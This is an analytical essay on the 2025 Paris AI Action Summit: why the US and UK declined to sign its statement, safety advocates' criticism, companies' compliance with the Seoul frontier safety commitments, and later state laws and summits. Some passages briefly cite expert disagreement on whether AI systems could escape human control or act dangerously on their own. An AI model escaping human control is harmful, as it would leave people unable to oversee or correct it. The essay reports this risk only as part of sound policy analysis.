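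The reported objections are more specific but come from unnamed sources. According to CSIS, the administration disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* mentions reports of concern over the words "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". Transformer had predicted trouble over such language when it published the leaked draft. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) cited sources on the eve of the leaders' session who thought American support unlikely.

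A government can reasonably refuse to sign even a non-binding text, because governments build on such texts. The Paris statement itself cites UN resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and the work of half a dozen other bodies, and its signatories "reaffirmed their commitment" to two new UN institutions. A government that doesn't want those institutions to influence rules for its companies has good reason not to sign. The signatories also put open models at the centre of their "solutions" just as a Chinese company had shown that it could supply a good one. A government worried about dependence on Chinese technology might not want to promote that approach in a text that China had also signed. This last point is an inference from Vance's speech, not a reason that any official gave.

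The case is weaker as a description of the statement itself. The signatories agreed to no regulation, and their three actions were an incubator and two ways of collecting information. Their position on work even resembled that of Vance, who promised American workers "a seat at the table" and wanted governments, businesses and labour organisations to cooperate.

The Bletchley declaration, which the United States joined alongside China in 2023, had already used the same vocabulary of inclusion, bias, human rights and the UN's development goals. The change of administration explains the US refusal better than any single sentence in the Paris statement. EU delegates first discussed a draft on 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump took office, and his government inherited a text written in a style that it rejected at home.

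### The British refusal

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government "agreed with much" of the text but did not sign because it found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington, saying, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

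A comparison of the summit texts supports the complaint about security. Britain had started the series because of risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks, which the Paris statement no longer mentioned. The statement's limit to civil uses does not explain the omission, since a terrorist group's misuse of a commercial model is not a military application. The complaint about governance also has merit. Signatories called for "global reflection" and better coordination without deciding which body should do what. This mattered to the British government, which was planning its own AI law and wanted it to fit a wider international approach, as the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) explained in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

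British critics were not persuaded. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, thought refusing to sign could undercut Britain's reputation for trustworthy AI.

Ministers did little to answer Birtwistle's question. In March, Feryal Clark told Parliament that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" but had not succeeded on every part (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove, although its stated objection was to things missing from the text. The science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July, Twycross's letter repeated the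 February explanation almost word for word. Ministers could have described the passage they had proposed, but they did not do so in these answers.

The United States may have influenced Britain's decision. Britain was trying to stay on good terms with Trump, who had just decided to impose steel and aluminium tariffs that would affect British exports. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer that if the United States declined to sign, Britain should "strongly consider" doing the same. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

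Britain's other decisions that week suggest that it was not simply following Washington. According to Clark, it signed summit agreements on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effects on the workforce. Climate Action also lists it among the ten countries that supported the coalition for sustainable AI, even though the environment was reportedly one of the subjects the Americans disliked. Still, weakness is an odd reason to reject a non-binding text, since a government can sign it and then publish what it thinks is missing. Britain's official reasons were probably sincere, but the American refusal made it much easier to act on them.

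### Two opposite complaints

CSIS concluded that the two governments had refused "for very different reasons", and the Law Gazette called those reasons apparently "contrary". No redraft could easily have satisfied both. To meet the British complaint, the drafters would have had to add passages on severe risks, and probably thresholds and a clearer division of work between international bodies. Vance's objections to precaution, and the reported US dislike of multilateral language, would have applied even more strongly to that text. Cutting the passages on inclusion, sustainability and the UN might have satisfied the United States, but it would have given the British even less on global governance.

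The American and British positions overlapped on national security. Vance wanted to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from hostile states, and the British wanted more in the statement about AI's threats to national security. The two governments might have agreed on a passage about adversaries acquiring powerful models. But China would very likely have refused to sign it, and losing China would have undone much of what France gained by widening the summit.

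## The safety advocates' criticism, tested against the evidence

Dario Amodei responded to the summit in a statement on Anthropic's website. He expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Given that timetable, he thought governments had neglected the need to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states in AI, deal with its security risks, and prepare for upheaval in the labour market. He worried about people using AI to build biological and other weapons, and about powerful systems acting dangerously on their own. He wanted governments to enforce transparency of companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure these risks.

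Only part of Amodei's criticism concerns frontier safety. On jobs, he asked governments to start by measuring AI's economic effects, and the signatories of the Paris statement had agreed to a network of observatories for that purpose. The summit was always unlikely to discuss keeping democracies in the lead, because China was expected to sign its closing text.

In a post quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Yoshua Bengio praised the discussions on health and the environment, but argued that their promises would come true only if leaders dealt with the risks of frontier models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was harsher, calling the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

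Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He called the statement a step backwards and said countries had not signed because it was weak (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). That fits Britain's explanation but not what is known of the American one. According to CSIS, his institute had urged countries not to sign. Yet a few weeks later, in its newsletter (*Meet PERCEY*), the institute called the American and British refusals "another miss" for cooperation. The two positions are consistent only if the institute had hoped that refusals would force a stronger text.

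David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, was disappointed for a different reason. He told Davies that governments had not dealt adequately with existing harms. He also wanted more discussion of poorer countries' access to computing power and their terms of trade with large technology companies. He was criticizing the summit for falling short on its hosts' own agenda, and more time on biological weapons would not have addressed that.

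The frontier safety critics objected to France's use of the summit series as well as to the text. They argued that AI was improving so quickly that a year without progress on safeguards mattered more than it would in most areas of diplomacy. The series was also unusual in bringing the leading developers together with both the American and Chinese governments. Like Velasco and colleagues, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* favoured a focus on advanced AI because no other forum specialised in it. Jobs, culture and development could be discussed elsewhere. On this view, France gave most of the agenda to those subjects at the expense of severe risks, which had no other dedicated forum.

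### The hosts' reply

The organisers could answer that frontier safety had its own place in the trust workstream. The Australian Government described that workstream's task as improving what Bletchley and Seoul had set up. Anne Bouverot objected only to the dominance of such work. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", she said before the summit, according to The News International (2025). Transformer reported that she called the most extreme risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

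Her better argument was that a small group of rich countries can agree on tests and thresholds but can't expect everyone else to apply them. DeepSeek had just shown that a capable open model can come from outside the group. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found general agreement that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI, even among people who disliked the push towards deregulation. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and civil society groups, was also fairly content. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), she said the right people were having the right conversations.

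An article in Tech Policy Press went further and welcomed the neglect of "far-fetched" risks. It wrongly described Seoul as focused almost exclusively on safety. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. In it, ministers covered education, copyright and energy use, and still took on the work on thresholds for severe risk. A broad agenda therefore did not have to push out frontier safety, so the critics were wrong to blame breadth as such, and the hosts can't use it as an excuse.

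### The work Paris inherited

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the time of the French summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces their text. Each company was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep the risks below them, and say what it would do if it could not. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model.

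The closest thing to a count at the deadline comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) listed twelve companies with frameworks. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, were not original signatories, which leaves ten of the sixteen. The table combines that count with the list of missing frameworks in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

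| Status soon after the summit | Original Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) |
| Published a related document that METR did not count | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing that METR counted | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The frameworks varied a lot in substance. By METR's reading, only six of the original sixteen companies had set conditions for halting development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere concentrated on risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and set no capability thresholds. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, concluded a week after the summit that most signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part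 of the commitment.

Still, the deadline did some good. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published safety frameworks around the time of the summit, and thezvi, who thought the meeting was a disaster, thought such frameworks would likely be the summit series' concrete legacy. The pressure seems to have eased after the deadline. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same twelve companies, which did not include Mistral, the host country's leading developer.

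The organisers had said that the trust workstream would take stock of the companies' commitments. The companies had promised to publish, but not to submit to a review in Paris. If Guillaume Poupard's group compared the companies' promises with their actions, its findings do not appear among the summit's main published results. Outside groups such as METR and the Midas Project drew up the public scorecards.

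The governments did worse than the companies. In Seoul they stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals on thresholds, but they published none by the deadline they had set themselves. France bears the most responsibility because it had the most influence over the agenda, but the United States, the United Kingdom and India had also endorsed the AI Seoul Summit text. The British government complained in Paris about unanswered security questions, although it had promised to help with some of that work.

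#### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's group published the first full International AI Safety Report on time, on 29 January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD had nominated the group's 96 experts, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025).

The experts divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects such as job losses and market concentration. They agreed that existing systems lacked the capability to escape human control, but differed widely on how likely such an escape was within the next several years. Wildeford noted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that they were also unsure about the pace of progress, which could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. When Bengio presented the findings, he said that proof of further risks, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, was "steadily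 appearing".

These findings contradict Bouverot's remark about "no evidence." But the experts did not present loss of control as an established danger, and some critics wrote as though the matter were settled.

Bengio gave that presentation at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 6 February, The Sun Malaysia reported. *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) states that the organisers had planned two scientific days, on 6 and 7 February, to give diplomats a basis for their discussions. Science therefore had a place in the official week, but a much smaller one once the leaders arrived. Transformer complained that the organisers had moved the report to a side event while company executives took the main stage, and CSIS also found that discussions of losing control of frontier AI took place at side events.

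An account of the summit in the library of AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunication agency, is franker than the hosts were, describing the report as out of step with a meeting that "looked to tools not rules". It also records that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). That may have been a joke, but it is consistent with the report's absence from the Paris statement.

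### Frontier safety outside the summits

Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI saw this as part of the same shift JD Vance expressed in his speech.

The new name is poor evidence of a retreat from severe risks. Ministers told the institute to concentrate on crime and threats to national security, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. They narrowed its remit towards Bengio's concerns and away from Leslie's, almost the reverse of what France had done with the summit. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, took the government's refusal to sign and its continued funding of the institute as signs that the government was willing to defend the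 Bletchley legacy.

The international network of safety institutes, which does not include China, also continued its work, and several members tested AI agents together in 2025. The American government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Neither new name includes the word "safety". The network can improve tests and make their results comparable, but it can't decide what governments should do when a model fails one, which the thresholds were supposed to settle.

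Bengio's group also continued, publishing two shorter updates in autumn 2025 and a second full report in February 2026, just before the next summit. Governments thus kept the scientific half of the Bletchley process, though they had stopped tying decisions to it.

Lawmakers in two American states have gone further than any summit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to produce safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. These laws make the central promise of the Seoul commitments a legal duty for the companies they cover, and come close to the enforced transparency that Amodei asked for.

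There is no good evidence that the summit helped or delayed these laws. SB 53 followed a broader California bill that the governor had vetoed in September 2024, five months before the summit. State legislators were already working on the problem and would probably have continued whatever the leaders had signed.

A duty to publish a framework does not make the framework strict. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute is a campaign group, so its grades deserve some caution.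 The changes to the pause commitments are stronger evidence because readers can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy.

By March 2025, all four of those companies had set conditions for halting development. The Seoul commitments let them revise their approach as long as they publicly explained why. A threshold agreed between governments would have given outsiders a fixed standard for judging those revisions. The critics' complaint on this point has become stronger since 2025, because companies have been revising their own limits and governments still have no common limits to hold them to.

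### New Delhi, Geneva and France's share of the blame

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its organisers took "people, planet and progress" as their guiding principles and set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others with subjects such as skills, inclusion, science and access to computing power. The design was similar to that of the Paris summit. Amodei's three issues were not at the top of the agenda, although he had asked for the next summit to put them there.

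More than 80 countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom, endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration. Governments called for secure and trustworthy AI but did not agree on thresholds for severe risk. Leading developers made new voluntary commitments at the summit, but these were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

The two new signatures help explain the refusals in Paris. Britain accepted a text that was hardly firmer on severe risks than the one it had rejected a year earlier, so its security objection can't have been absolute. The American delegation signed while still rejecting global governance of AI. The Trump administration was evidently willing to endorse a non-binding summit text, which suggests that the particular language and commitments in the Paris statement mattered to its decision there.

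Switzerland is due to host the following summit in Geneva in 2027. Each host has been largely free to set the agenda, so the Swiss could bring the thresholds back. Before Paris, GovAI suggested that participants agree on a more transparent way to choose hosts, and raised the possibility of favouring countries with frontier developers. Favouring them might protect the summits' original subject, but it would exclude most countries from hosting, probably including Switzerland.

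The change of direction has therefore lasted through at least one more summit. The dates help show how much of it was France's doing. Bouverot had set the summit's direction by July 2024, months before Donald Trump won the presidential election in November and DeepSeek released its reasoning model on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Neither event can explain the agenda France had already settled.

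DeepSeek's low-cost success helps to explain the mood in Paris, because it encouraged governments to think that they could still compete. Stanford HAI lists it with French ambition and the open-source movement among the forces behind the shift. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings, leaders were more interested in getting large data centres built at home than in safety. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the summit that the biggest risk "could be missing out".

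Some critics also held Washington responsible for the text. thezvi wrote that the American delegation had demanded the removal of severe risks from it, and quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, as saying that American orders had ruled out any mention of existential risk, AI's environmental cost or the UN. Neither gives a source. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim can't be right as stated, because the signatories wrote about AI's energy use and endorsed two UN bodies. Trump's officials had been in office for only ten days by the date of the leaked draft. They may have influenced its paragraph on trust and safety, but France had wanted to move away from safety long before they took office.

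The American position limited what a more willing host could have achieved. Nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories are American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A threshold that the US government rejected would have had little influence on them, and Vance's speech makes it hard to believe that his government would have accepted one in February 2025. Even without American agreement, France could have published draft thresholds with the other governments that had promised them in Seoul, or at least set a new date for doing so.
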